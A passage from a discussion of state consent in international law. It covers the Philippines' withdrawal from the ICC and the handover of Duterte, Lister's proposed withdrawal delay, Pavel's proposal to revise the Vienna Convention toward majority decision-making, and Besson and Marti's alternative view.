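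Exit protects a state from a rule but can also let its leaders escape scrutiny. The Philippines left the International Criminal Court in 2019, after the court had begun to examine killings in President Rodrigo Duterte's war on drugs. The court kept jurisdiction over crimes committed while the country was a member, and in March 2025 the Philippines handed Duterte over. The philosopher Matt Lister would make any state wait six months to a year before withdrawing from an international court, so that it could not leave just before breaking the rules. Pavel replies that governments can plan further ahead than that.

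Pavel would go beyond these remedies and rewrite the Vienna Convention. The new version would list subjects on which states decide by majority or supermajority, including climate change and the use of force, and would strengthen every state's basic rights, including access to impartial courts. It would at first bind only the states that signed it. She expects it to become customary law binding all states once enough have joined, but a state that objects persistently while a custom is forming can generally stay outside it. The great powers have the most to lose from majority votes on the use of force, so they would have strong reason to object from the start. Besson and Marti, in *From Equal State Consent to Equal Public Participation*, would instead shift attention from the equality of consenting states to the equal participation of the public.
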